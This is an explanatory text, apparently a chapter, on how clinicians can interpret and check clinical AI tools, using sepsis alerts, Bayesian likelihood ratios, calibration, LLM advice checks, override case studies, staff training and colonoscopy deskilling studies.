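The answer to the first question is the same for every patient, so a clinician has to learn it only once for each tool. The answers to the other questions depend on the patient.

### What the tool predicts, and by when

A tool labelled "sepsis risk" predicts sepsis as its developers defined it. Dutta and colleagues applied several standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Under the definition used to train Epic's model, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and 11.4% of flagged visits were true cases at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity. Under the definition behind official US quality reports, the figures were 1.2% and 6.8%.

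The prediction period can matter even more. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the model's first version in two county emergency departments. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6%. A nurse who took the 31% as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours would overestimate it by a factor of four. The median warning time was zero minutes, so in at least half of the cases the alert came no earlier than the sepsis.

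The newer version has the same gap. At Emory, Wong and colleagues found that a score above the threshold meant a 4% chance of sepsis within four hours, 5% within 12 hours and 14% at some point in the stay.

### Whether the test patients resemble this one

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling name the intended patients, describe the data behind the tool and report its results, including any groups in which its accuracy was untested or varied widely. A clinician can compare her patient with that description by age, other illnesses, place of care and stage of the illness.

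How well a model distinguishes between patients can depend on where they are treated, which is easy to overlook because the score looks the same on every ward. Dutta and colleagues report that the Epic model's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They explain that nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal measurements, so the model has less to distinguish them by.

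When a patient differs from the people an AI tool was tested on, the tool's published accuracy is a bad guide to how well it will work for that patient. If nobody has tested the tool on similar patients, the clinician can still use a flag as a prompt to examine the patient, but should not skip the examination because no flag appears.

### Missing and wrong inputs

Software can fill gaps in the record in ways that hide an illness. In Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, the software defaulted to room air when the field for oxygen treatment was empty. If a nurse starts oxygen at 14:00 and charts it at 15:00, for an hour the model receives a good oxygen level and no sign that the patient needs supplemental oxygen to reach it.

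A clinician at the bedside can't check every input to such a model, but she can check the patient's name, the time of the latest results and the two or three values that would matter most to her own judgement. If one of these is wrong, she can't work out in her head what the score should have been, so she should correct the record and decide without the score until the model recalculates it.

### What a flag is worth

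Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease after a test result, and it is easiest to use with odds. Among patients with a positive result, the odds of disease are the number who have the disease and test positive, divided by the number who don't have it and test positive:

odds after a positive result = (share with disease × sensitivity) ÷ (share without disease × (1 − specificity))

The right-hand side splits into two factors. The share with the disease divided by the share without it is the odds before the test. The rest depends only on the test, and statisticians call it the likelihood ratio:

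odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a ÷ (a + b).

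| Chance before the test | Odds before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2:98 | 18:98, or 16% | 0.22:98, or 0.2% |
| 20% | 20:80 | 180:80, or 69% | 2.2:80, or 2.7% |

The same flag is probably wrong for the first patient and probably right for the second. A negative result is reassuring for both, but the second patient's risk after it is still higher than the first patient's risk before the test.

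An AI tool can be much better at ruling a disease out than at ruling it in. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* tested AI services that look for bleeding in the skull on CT scans, and found an overall sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.4%. These give a positive likelihood ratio of about 7.6 and a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.05. About a third of the scans in the study showed a bleed, so 78% of the positive results were right. In an emergency department where 5% of scanned patients have a bleed, only 29% of positive results would be right, but a negative result would lower the chance of a bleed to about 0.2%.

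The starting chance should come from patients like this one, not from the whole hospital. In Dutta and colleagues' data, sepsis occurred in 18.2% of visits that triage staff rated at the highest urgency, 1.8% of those they rated "urgent" and 0.1% of those they rated "less urgent".

The likelihood ratio can also vary from patient to patient. Tuttle and colleagues report the Epic model's sensitivity and specificity by age, and the ratios below are calculated from those figures.

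| Age | Sepsis among all stays | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Sepsis among flagged stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 44 | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 6.6 | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 2.1 | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet a flag was less likely to be right in the oldest group. The model flagged nearly a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, perhaps because their other illnesses produce similar measurements. A clinician who applied the ratio for all ages to a flagged 80-year-old man would overestimate his risk of sepsis. These ratios are rough because only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis and because, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, their sensitivity covers the eight hours before sepsis while their specificity covers the whole stay.

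### When a score is not a probability

Some scores from 0 to 100 only rank patients by risk, even though they look like percentages. Dutta and colleagues found that the Epic model's PPV never rose above 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached, so a patient with one of the highest scores in the hospital was still more likely not to have sepsis than to have it.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, explains that a model can rank every patient correctly and still give risks that are all too high. When a condition is rare, developers often give each case extra weight in training so that the model doesn't learn to ignore it, and this can inflate the predicted risks. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, high predicted risks stayed too extreme even after a statistical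 correction, which the paper attributes to this weighting.

Another cause is moving the model to a new hospital. If 10% of patients had the event where the developers trained the model and 4% have it here, the odds before any test are 0.375 times what they were there. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule implies that the model's odds should be multiplied by 0.375 too. To check the model's predictions, staff can group past patients by predicted risk and count how many in each group had the event. The figures in this table are invented, but the patterns are typical.

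| Predicted risk | Well calibrated | Too high throughout | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% had the event | 2% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| 50% | 49% | 27% | 35% |

All three versions rank the patients in the same order, so a ranking measure such as the AUC would not show the difference between them. A clinician at the second hospital who sees "20%" should read it as 9%. If her hospital has no such table, she can safely read the score only as higher or lower than other patients' scores.

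A clinician's own experience is weak evidence of whether a tool's predicted risks match what happens to patients. Of 20 patients with a true risk of 20%, four would have the event on average, but anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. Checking the predictions requires counting events among hundreds of patients, then repeating the count within patient groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes how researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System did this for a tool already in use, including checking whether its calibration had changed for particular groups of patients.

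### A low risk that depends on treatment

A model learns from patients whom doctors treated, so its predictions include the effect of that treatment. Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 20% chance of a dangerous clot without a preventive drug and 5% with it, and that 90% of those in the training data received the drug. Their average risk is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and a model that takes no account of the drug will show 6.5% for the next such patient. That prediction is accurate for patients under the usual care. But if the hospital gives the drug only when the predicted risk is above 10%, her doctor will withhold it, and her real risk will be 20%.

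Treatment can also make a sick patient's inputs look better. Paracetamol brings down a fever, and intravenous fluids raise blood pressure for a while. If the score then drops from 40 to 15, the drop may reflect these treatments while the infection continues. A clinician should check what the patient received between the two scores before taking the drop as a sign of recovery.

The error can also be in the opposite direction when a model counts treatment as a sign of disease, as the first Epic model did with antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which that model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version, they found no similar drop after excluding scores that followed antibiotic orders.

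A follow-up test can mislead clinicians about whether the AI was right the first time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) looked at scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. In cases where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot before the second scan.

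### Counting the same evidence twice

A clinician using Bayes' rule can multiply one likelihood ratio after another only if each result adds new information. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1:4. The clinician sees a shadow on the chest X-ray, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4:4, or 50%. An AI tool with a likelihood ratio of 9 then flags the same X-ray. Multiplying again would raise the odds to 9:1, or 90%, but that is too high if the AI is responding to the same shadow.

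The correct answer may be much lower. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 160 of them and in 160 of the other 800. The AI flags 180 of the 200 and 80 of the 800, which gives its likelihood ratio of 9. But it responds to the same shadow as the doctor, so nearly all its false flags are in patients who have the shadow. Among patients with the shadow, it flags 154 of the 160 with pneumonia and 77 of the 160 without it. For these patients, its likelihood ratio is only 2, and the chance of pneumonia after both findings is 154 out of 231, or 67%.

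The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made this mistake even though they knew that the AI used only the X-ray. Among X-rays with the same correct answer, the radiologists' unaided estimates were higher where the AI's prediction was higher, which shows that the overlap was real.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when an AI output improves a person's decisions and when it harms them. In the model, an output's benefit is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from combining the two badly. If the AI and the person share little information, the output helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. If they share most of it, either the person or the AI should decide alone. The model uses no patient data and assumes that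 people never learn to allow for the overlap, though a trained clinician might.

No vendor is likely to publish the likelihood ratio of a flag in patients who already have a shadow. A workable shortcut is to count only the stronger of the two findings when the AI has marked what the doctor has already seen. In the example, the AI flag alone would raise the probability from 20% to 69%, close to the correct 67%. The same caution applies when a nurse is worried about a fast pulse and then sees a high sepsis score, because the pulse is one of the model's inputs. A second AI tool that reads the same X-ray also adds less information than it appears to.

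Evidence adds more when it comes from a source the AI didn't use. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a white patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, and its absence makes cancer more likely. An AI that receives only the image can't take the cough into account, so the doctor can give it full weight.

Amin and colleagues note that separate sources of evidence can be especially valuable when a disease is rare. If a patient has a 1% chance of a disease, a bedside finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises that chance to 8%, as does an AI result with the same ratio. If the two are independent, together they raise it to 45%. A doctor who treats when the chance is above 30% would therefore treat only if both were present.

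### What the result would change

A clinician can decide how sure she needs to be before she looks at the output. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a doctor acts when:

odds of disease > harm of acting needlessly ÷ harm of missing the disease

If missing a pneumonia is ten times as bad as giving an unnecessary antibiotic, the clinician should treat when the odds of pneumonia exceed 1:10, a chance of about 9%.

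Some results can't move her estimate across the treatment threshold. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a patient who starts at 60% still has a 14% chance of pneumonia after a negative result, so she needn't wait for the result before starting the antibiotic. A patient who starts at 0.5% has only a 4% chance after a positive result. With this tool and threshold, the result can change her decision about the antibiotic only if her initial estimate is between about 1% and 47%. Outside that range, an output can still be worth reading if it raises a possibility she had not considered, such as a collapsed lung.

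### Checking written advice from an LLM

Advice from an LLM rarely comes with a sensitivity or a likelihood ratio, so the clinician has to check its content. For example, a 72-year-old woman has burning when she passes urine, and an LLM that has read her record writes: "Uncomplicated bladder infection. Normal kidney function, no drug allergies. Trimethoprim for three days, in line with national guidance."

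*Checking the facts taken from the record.* The doctor opens the laboratory results and finds that the normal kidney test is 14 months old and that last week's test showed reduced function. She should check every fact that could reverse the advice, along with its date, but can check the others less carefully.

To find omissions, she has to start from the record, because rereading the advice will not reveal what it left out. She goes down the lists of drugs, allergies, diagnoses and recent results, and asks whether the advice should have mentioned each entry. The patient takes spironolactone, a heart drug that raises potassium. Trimethoprim can raise potassium too, and poor kidney function adds to the danger.

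The clinician needs to open the cited "national guidance" and find the relevant passage before relying on it. The guidance does recommend a three-day course, but for women with normal kidney function.

*The clinician looks for findings that would make this the wrong treatment.* Fever or flank pain would suggest that the infection has reached a kidney, and three days of treatment would then be too short. The LLM can't feel for tenderness, so she has to examine the patient. This step is most useful when the advice matches what she already thought. AHRQ warns that people scrutinise an output less when it fits their suspicions, and that a plausible diagnosis can stop them from considering others.

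*Fluent wording does not indicate confidence.* The sentence about kidney function reads as smoothly with an old test result as it would with one from yesterday. If the LLM adds that it is "95% certain", that number needs the same calibration check as any other score. The clinician would learn more from a new potassium result than from asking the model whether it is sure or giving the same notes to a second model, since either would give her another opinion based on the same incomplete evidence.

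In this case, the diagnosis of a bladder infection may well be right but the prescription unsafe. The doctor can accept the diagnosis and choose a different antibiotic that suits the woman's kidneys.

### A case for overriding

A seven-year-old girl with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition in which bones break easily, has fallen off a sofa. She won't use her left arm, which is tender at one spot. An AI tool detects no fracture on the X-ray, but the radiologist thinks she can see a faint line across one of the forearm bones at the tender spot.

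The tool predicts whether this image shows a fracture today, which is what the radiologist wants to know. The images are good quality and show the correct arm. But the tool's labelling describes tests in children with ordinary bones, and this girl's are thin and bowed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with her condition. In 59 instances, five or more radiologists reported a fracture that the AI did not, and they were right in 52. One radiologist deserves less trust than five who agree, so these figures support her reading but don't settle the matter.

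She therefore works through the odds. Before the X-ray, she puts the chance of a fracture at 60% (odds of 3:2), based on the fall, the condition and the tender arm. She judges a line like this to be five times as common with a fracture as without one, which raises the chance to 88%. She doesn't know how much the all-clear should lower that figure in a child like this, but the chance would still be 45% if it cut the odds ninefold and 27% if it cut them twentyfold.

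An unnecessary splint would bother the girl for ten days, but a missed fracture could shift and heal crooked. The radiologist would splint even at a 10% chance of fracture, so uncertainty about the AI does not affect the decision. She overrides the AI, records "osteogenesis imperfecta, tender over the line" as her reason, and requests another X-ray for when healing bone would be visible.

She should, however, accept the all-clear if the same faint line appears in a healthy child with a painless arm, like the children in the tool's tests. If the chance before the X-ray were 5%, the line would raise it to 21%, and the all-clear, which cuts the odds ninefold, would lower it to 3%.

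### A case for changing her mind

A radiologist reads a 58-year-old woman's screening mammogram and calls it normal. The software then shows an alert and marks a small dense area in the left breast. The radiologist had seen the area and taken it for ordinary tissue.

The tool predicts whether cancer is visible now, not whether the patient will develop it in the next five years. Its developers tested it on women of her age in routine screening, and the image set is complete and belongs to her. The radiologist's first instinct is to dismiss the tool's mark, because fewer than one in 100 women at screening have cancer and she has already examined the images herself.

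A clinician who disagrees with an AI has reason to hesitate. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, counted readings in which consultants and an AI disagreed. The AI was right in 157 of the 236 readings where it alone reported a cancer, and the consultant was right in 66 of the 83 where only the consultant did. Whichever reported a cancer was usually right, but these shares depend on how many of the women in the study had cancer. In routine screening, many more of the AI's marks would be false.

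The German screening programme offers a better starting point for estimating the chance of cancer after an alert, because at least 9% of its alerts (204 of 2,233) concerned a woman with cancer. All of these alerts followed a normal reading, so the 9% already accounts for that reading. A radiologist who lowered the figure because the area had looked harmless to her would be counting her first impression twice.

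She has the woman's mammogram from two years ago, which the software lacks. Before opening it, she decides what would change her mind. If the dense area was already there and looked the same, she would judge that finding ten times as likely without cancer as with it, and the chance of cancer would fall from 9% to 1%. If the area is new, she would judge that three times as likely with cancer as without it, and the chance would rise to 23%. Her programme recalls women for further tests when the chance reaches about 3%, so the old image will determine whether she recalls this woman.

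The area the AI marked is not on the earlier image, so the clinician changes her reading and calls the woman back. The record keeps the clinician's first answer, the AI's mark and her reason for the change, "new since last screen".

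## Training staff and preserving their own skill

The radiologist who overrode the fracture software knew that its developers had tested it on children with ordinary bones, and the one who recalled the woman with a dense area knew that her software had no access to earlier mammograms. Both had to be taught these limits because they could not have worked them out from the images.

Staff need general knowledge of AI, knowledge of the particular tool they use, and practice in disagreeing with it. General knowledge applies to every tool and includes the facts that a score may only rank patients, that software may fill gaps in the record, and that an LLM's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Staff also need to know which patients their particular tool suits, which facts it never receives, and where it tends to go wrong. For example, a nurse may need to know that about six in seven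 of her ward's sepsis alerts are false, which a general course can't teach her. Practice in disagreeing means refusing wrong advice under time pressure and explaining the refusal to a colleague.

Lectures can cover the first two but are a poor way to teach the third. A doctor can pass a written test on automation bias and still sign a wrong dose later the same day, because she knew what problem the test was about but the dose looked right to her.

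### Who needs which training

The NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, which then planned training for NHS staff in England, published two reports on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. In the first, Health Education England recommends that professionals in all roles and at every career stage learn to evaluate and use AI. The second, from 2022, groups staff by what they do with AI. For example, a "Driver" leads the introduction of AI in a region or organization, while a "Creator" builds the tools. Hospital Times' *New research calls for all health and care staff to be trained* notes that these two groups need different teaching. All staff would get basic training, and those who use AI tools in clinical practice would also get specialist training, according to Digital Health's *NHS report calls for artificial intelligence training for all staff* (2022).

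Ward staff need finer distinctions than these. The table shows one way a hospital with a sepsis alert and an LLM that drafts treatment advice might divide the teaching.

| Staff | General knowledge | This tool | Practice in disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who act on the output | Short course | Before first use | Full session with seeded errors |
| Nurses who receive alerts | Same course | Before first use, including what they may do without a doctor | Full session, plus rehearsing a disagreement with a doctor |
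| Trainees | Spread over their training | After they can do the task unaided | Repeated, with a supervisor |
| Temporary staff | Proof of a course elsewhere | One-page card at the start of the shift | Short test, or a colleague handles their alerts |
| Supervisors | Enough to question a trainee's prompts | Same as the people they supervise | Full session, plus practice in reviewing someone else's decision |
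| Staff who buy or configure the tool | Course on testing and statistics | In most detail | Watching a session |

Temporary staff are the hardest group to train. An agency nurse who arrives at 20:00 can't take a 90-minute session before her shift, but she can read a card that explains what the alert predicts, how often it is right, the two most common reasons it is wrong, and whom to call. A certificate from another hospital shows that she can question an alert, but she may not know this one, because the other hospital may use a different threshold.

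The goal of the NHS reports is to build confidence, but confidence is a risky measure of training because it can rise without a clear gain in accuracy, as it did in the AICare study. If a survey shows that staff are more confident after a course, the hospital still has to check whether they catch more errors.

### A curriculum for endoscopists

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has written a more detailed curriculum for doctors who use AI to find and assess growths in the gut. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues report that a 25-member task force searched for evidence, found no prospective studies it could grade, and wrote six statements based on expert opinion. The task force, its advisers and other members of the society then voted anonymously on them.

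All six statements passed in the first round. Voters agreed that endoscopists need basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI (93%), a basic understanding of AI (90%) and practical training with approved systems (99%). They also agreed that endoscopists should know the biases that affect people who work with AI (93%) and should learn not to rely on it exclusively (97%). The last statement they agreed on was that departments should monitor quality before, during and after introducing AI (92%).

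The curriculum covers four biases: automation bias, anchoring, algorithm aversion and conservatism. An example of anchoring is an endoscopist treating normal tissue because the software marked a light reflection as a polyp. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even when its later advice is right. Conservatism is holding on to a first belief despite new information. Mori and colleagues list five remedies for automation bias, only one of which is training. The others concern the tool and the working conditions, such as reducing false alarms and mental load, so a hospital that responds to every error with more training neglects most of the remedies.

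The votes measure expert opinion. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, that had tested training in how to interact with AI.

### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

Senior doctors are usually better than their trainees at what they teach. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*), Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) point out that trainees are often better than their supervisors at using LLMs. They see no harm in handing routine tasks to AI, since that frees attention for harder ones, but they worry about trainees who hand over clinical reasoning itself.

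They distinguish deskilling from two related problems. "Never-skilling" is failing to develop an essential skill, and "mis-skilling" is learning the AI's errors or biases as correct. In one study they cite, more than a third of advanced medical students failed to notice wrong answers that an LLM gave to clinical scenarios.

In DEFT-AI, a supervisor has a short conversation with a trainee about a case in which the trainee used AI. For example, they might discuss a man with a red, swollen calf after the trainee asked an LLM about him and it suggested a skin infection. Hill's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* sets out the method's steps for teachers.

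| Step | What the supervisor does | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asks what the trainee thought and what she typed | She had wondered about a clot, but typed only "red, warm, swollen calf" |
| Evidence | Asks what supports and opposes the answer, and whether she read the AI's sources | He had a knee operation two weeks ago, which makes a clot more likely |
| Feedback | Asks where her reasoning and the AI's answer parted, and which was right | Her first thought was better founded than the answer she accepted |
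| Teaching | Names the clinical lesson and the AI lesson | Ask about recent surgery; the model can't allow for a fact she leaves out |
| AI recommendation | Advises her on using AI next time | She writes her own list of diagnoses first |

The supervisor can ask most of these questions without special knowledge of LLMs, but she needs to know that the trainee used one. Hill warns that residents will use AI badly and in private if their teachers never use it in front of them.

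Abdulnour and colleagues also describe two ways of working with AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* explains that a "cyborg" intertwines her work with the AI's throughout a task, while a "centaur" divides the work and keeps critical oversight. According to *Educational strategies for supervision of AI use*, a summary of the article, the centaur's approach suits high-risk tasks and the cyborg's suits well-defined, low-risk ones. A trainee might therefore edit a patient leaflet sentence by sentence with an LLM, but work out a cancer patient's treatment herself before asking the LLM to check for gaps.

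Other proposals add more formal checks. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that learners use the patient's history and examination to justify why they kept or dropped each diagnosis on an AI's list, and that supervisors periodically read the logs of learners' conversations with AI. The logs could reveal habits that a single case would not, such as never mentioning a patient's drugs. But trainees who expect to be judged on their logs may switch to a private account.

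*From authoring to editing* applies the same three risks to notes that AI writes from recorded consultations. Students would learn to find invented facts, omissions and statements attributed to the wrong person, first in simulation and then on clinical placements. This skill matters because a trainee who edits a finished note can skip deciding what was important, which they would have to do if they wrote the note themselves.

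### What trials of training can show

To measure whether training prevents errors, researchers need four groups: trained and untrained clinicians, each with sound or flawed advice. The benefit of training is then:

points saved = fall in score among untrained clinicians − fall in score among trained clinicians

All the physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues had completed the 20-hour course, so the 14-point fall in their scores when the advice was flawed does not show whether the course helped. The course prevented 11 points of the loss if untrained physicians' scores would have fallen by 25, but none if they would also have fallen by 14. A test of the course also needs trained and untrained groups that receive sound advice, because a course that makes physicians suspicious of all advice could reduce the fall by lowering their scores when the advice is right.

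The later trial of benchmark figures and traffic lights has the same limit, since all of its participants had training too. But the cues still raised their scores, so a better display helped even people who had been trained.

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues tested access to an LLM but did not test instruction in using one. *From Tool to Teammate* reports better results from a trial that built the instructions into the software. A hospital can also build some of what a prompting course teaches into its software, so that it reaches doctors who missed the course and agency nurses.

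There is little evidence on the effect of introducing clinicians to a tool's errors. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, every radiologist had the same introduction to the AI's output, so the experiment could not measure its effect. A radiologist can also know what the output looks like without knowing when the AI is more accurate than she is. To learn that, she would have to see her own answer, the AI's and the correct one side by side for many cases.

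Clinicians rarely get this kind of feedback, in studies or at work. Penda Health's coaching in Nairobi came closest to providing it in live care, but nobody can separate the coaching's effect from that of the faster software.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial, discusses two studies of medical students. One followed students who used AI under supervision and asked them what they had gained. The other, a simulated experiment, weighed the benefit of AI explanations against the harm of plausible misinformation. The editorial concludes that the effects may depend on the student and the setting, so there is reason to test each student's work with AI rather than assume that one course suits everyone.

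### One session with seeded errors

Simulation lets clinicians practise rejecting AI advice without risk to patients. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes a simulator with deliberate faults in the AI, where learners have to notice errors, question the output and correct it. The following session applies that idea to the warfarin software. Its numbers are illustrative and have not been tested as a standard.

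The session takes 90 minutes and uses invented patients in a copy of the record system. Participants begin with six practice cases and see the right answer after each one. They then work through 24 scored cases at two minutes each, with no feedback until the end.

| Scored cases | What the software shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Sound advice in an ordinary case | Accept |
| 4 | Sound advice that looks odd, such as an unusually high dose for a patient who needs it | Check, then accept |
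| 4 | Wrong advice, based on an old INR, another patient's weight, the wrong target range or a missing drug | Check, then reject |
| 2 | No advice, though the patient needs a dose change | Act without a prompt |

Six of the 24 cases (25%) therefore contain an error. Each error leaves a sign in the record that a careful person can find, because participants would learn only helplessness from errors that nobody could detect. The odd-looking cases prevent participants from passing by rejecting whatever surprises them. The two silent cases test for omission errors, which the session would miss if every case included a recommendation.

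To pass, a participant has to catch at least five of the six errors and accept at least 16 of the 18 sound outputs. An overall percentage would be inadequate because someone who accepts every output scores 75%.

With so few cases, luck still affects who passes. A clinician who catches half of all errors has an 11% chance of catching at least five of six. One who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound advice has an 83% chance of passing both parts, so about one in six such clinicians will fail. A first failure should therefore lead to feedback and another attempt with new cases, not a mark on the clinician's record.

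The session ends with a discussion of the answers. The trainer shows each participant the sign they missed in the record, such as the date of the INR, and spends as much time on sound advice that people rejected as on errors they accepted. Nurses and doctors can then rehearse the conversation that follows when someone refuses the software's dose, with one of them playing a colleague who insists on it.

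After a software update, the hospital runs its stored cases through the new version before staff use it. Any case whose output changes is a candidate for a short refresher. Updates that fix an error also call for retraining. Suppose the old version ignored antibiotics that interact with warfarin, and staff learned to lower the warfarin doses it recommended for patients taking those antibiotics. If the new version already allows for the interaction, a nurse who keeps her old habit will lower a dose that the software has already reduced.

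### How too many errors teach distrust

If one AI output in 24 is bad, as in the Kenyan trial, a training session would need 144 cases to include six errors. At two minutes per case, that would take almost five hours. Trainers therefore have to make errors more common than they are at work, but participants may then expect errors too often when they return to the clinic.

Suppose an unusual dose is five times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. The chance that advice with an unusual dose is wrong also depends on how often the advice is wrong overall.

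| Share of wrong advice | Chance that an unusual dose is wrong | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | Reject unless something supports it |
| 25% | 63% | Check, expecting an error |
| 1 in 24 | 18% | Check, expecting it to be right |

If a doctor has learned to reject unusual doses on sight from a training session in which half the AI's recommendations were wrong, those rejections will be mistaken about four times in five at work. She may not notice, because her own plan will usually look reasonable too.

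Training clinicians to distrust AI recommendations can do more harm than good. Of 1,000 recommendations, about 42 are bad. If training raises the share of these errors that clinicians catch from 50% to 80%, they catch about 13 more. But if it also raises the share of sound recommendations they reject from 2% to 10%, they reject about 77 more, or six for every extra error caught. Whether the training helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but nobody should adopt it without knowing how much more sound advice clinicians will reject.

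Trainers can limit the problem by telling participants how often the tool is wrong in real use and by rewarding them for checking its output rather than rejecting it. Short follow-up sets of cases also help. Ten cases a month, with five errors spread unpredictably over the year, match the rate of one in 24. Most sets then contain no error, so participants can't assume that there is one to find.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

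Clinicians who practice with a tool may get less practice working without it. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

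Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to mark polyps on the video at the end of 2021. The software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

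Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, though the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the free places to patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than those seen earlier, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third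 of patients in both periods. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that factors other than AI may have influenced the result.

Colonoscopies performed with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A loss of skill or attention among the endoscopists could have lowered their results even with the software. But a change in patients could also have lowered the later rates, both with and without AI, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

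Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Many of these trials compare the same doctors in the same period, and using AI may make those doctors worse on the days without it. In Poland, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection had been before.

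Doctors seem unlikely to forget in three months what they have practised for 28 years, but the way they look at a screen could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using detection software, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention harms the patient as much as a lost skill, but it may be quicker to reverse.

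### What happened when the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial tested how endoscopists performed after AI software was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

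| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 endoscopists had lower detection rates than at the start, five had higher rates and two were unchanged.

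Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the effect fades once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw a tool permanently, but it wouldn't help when software fails for an afternoon, because doctors would then be in the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

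The two results may not conflict. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the estimate ranges from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The lower limit would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The adjusted Polish estimate ranges from 47% to 11% lower odds, so a true reduction in odds of 15% or 20% would fit both studies, although they measured different things.

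The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. The third phase came about 17 months after the first, and they should have improved with practice in that time. A loss of skill from using AI could have cancelled that gain, but there was no group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether it did. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

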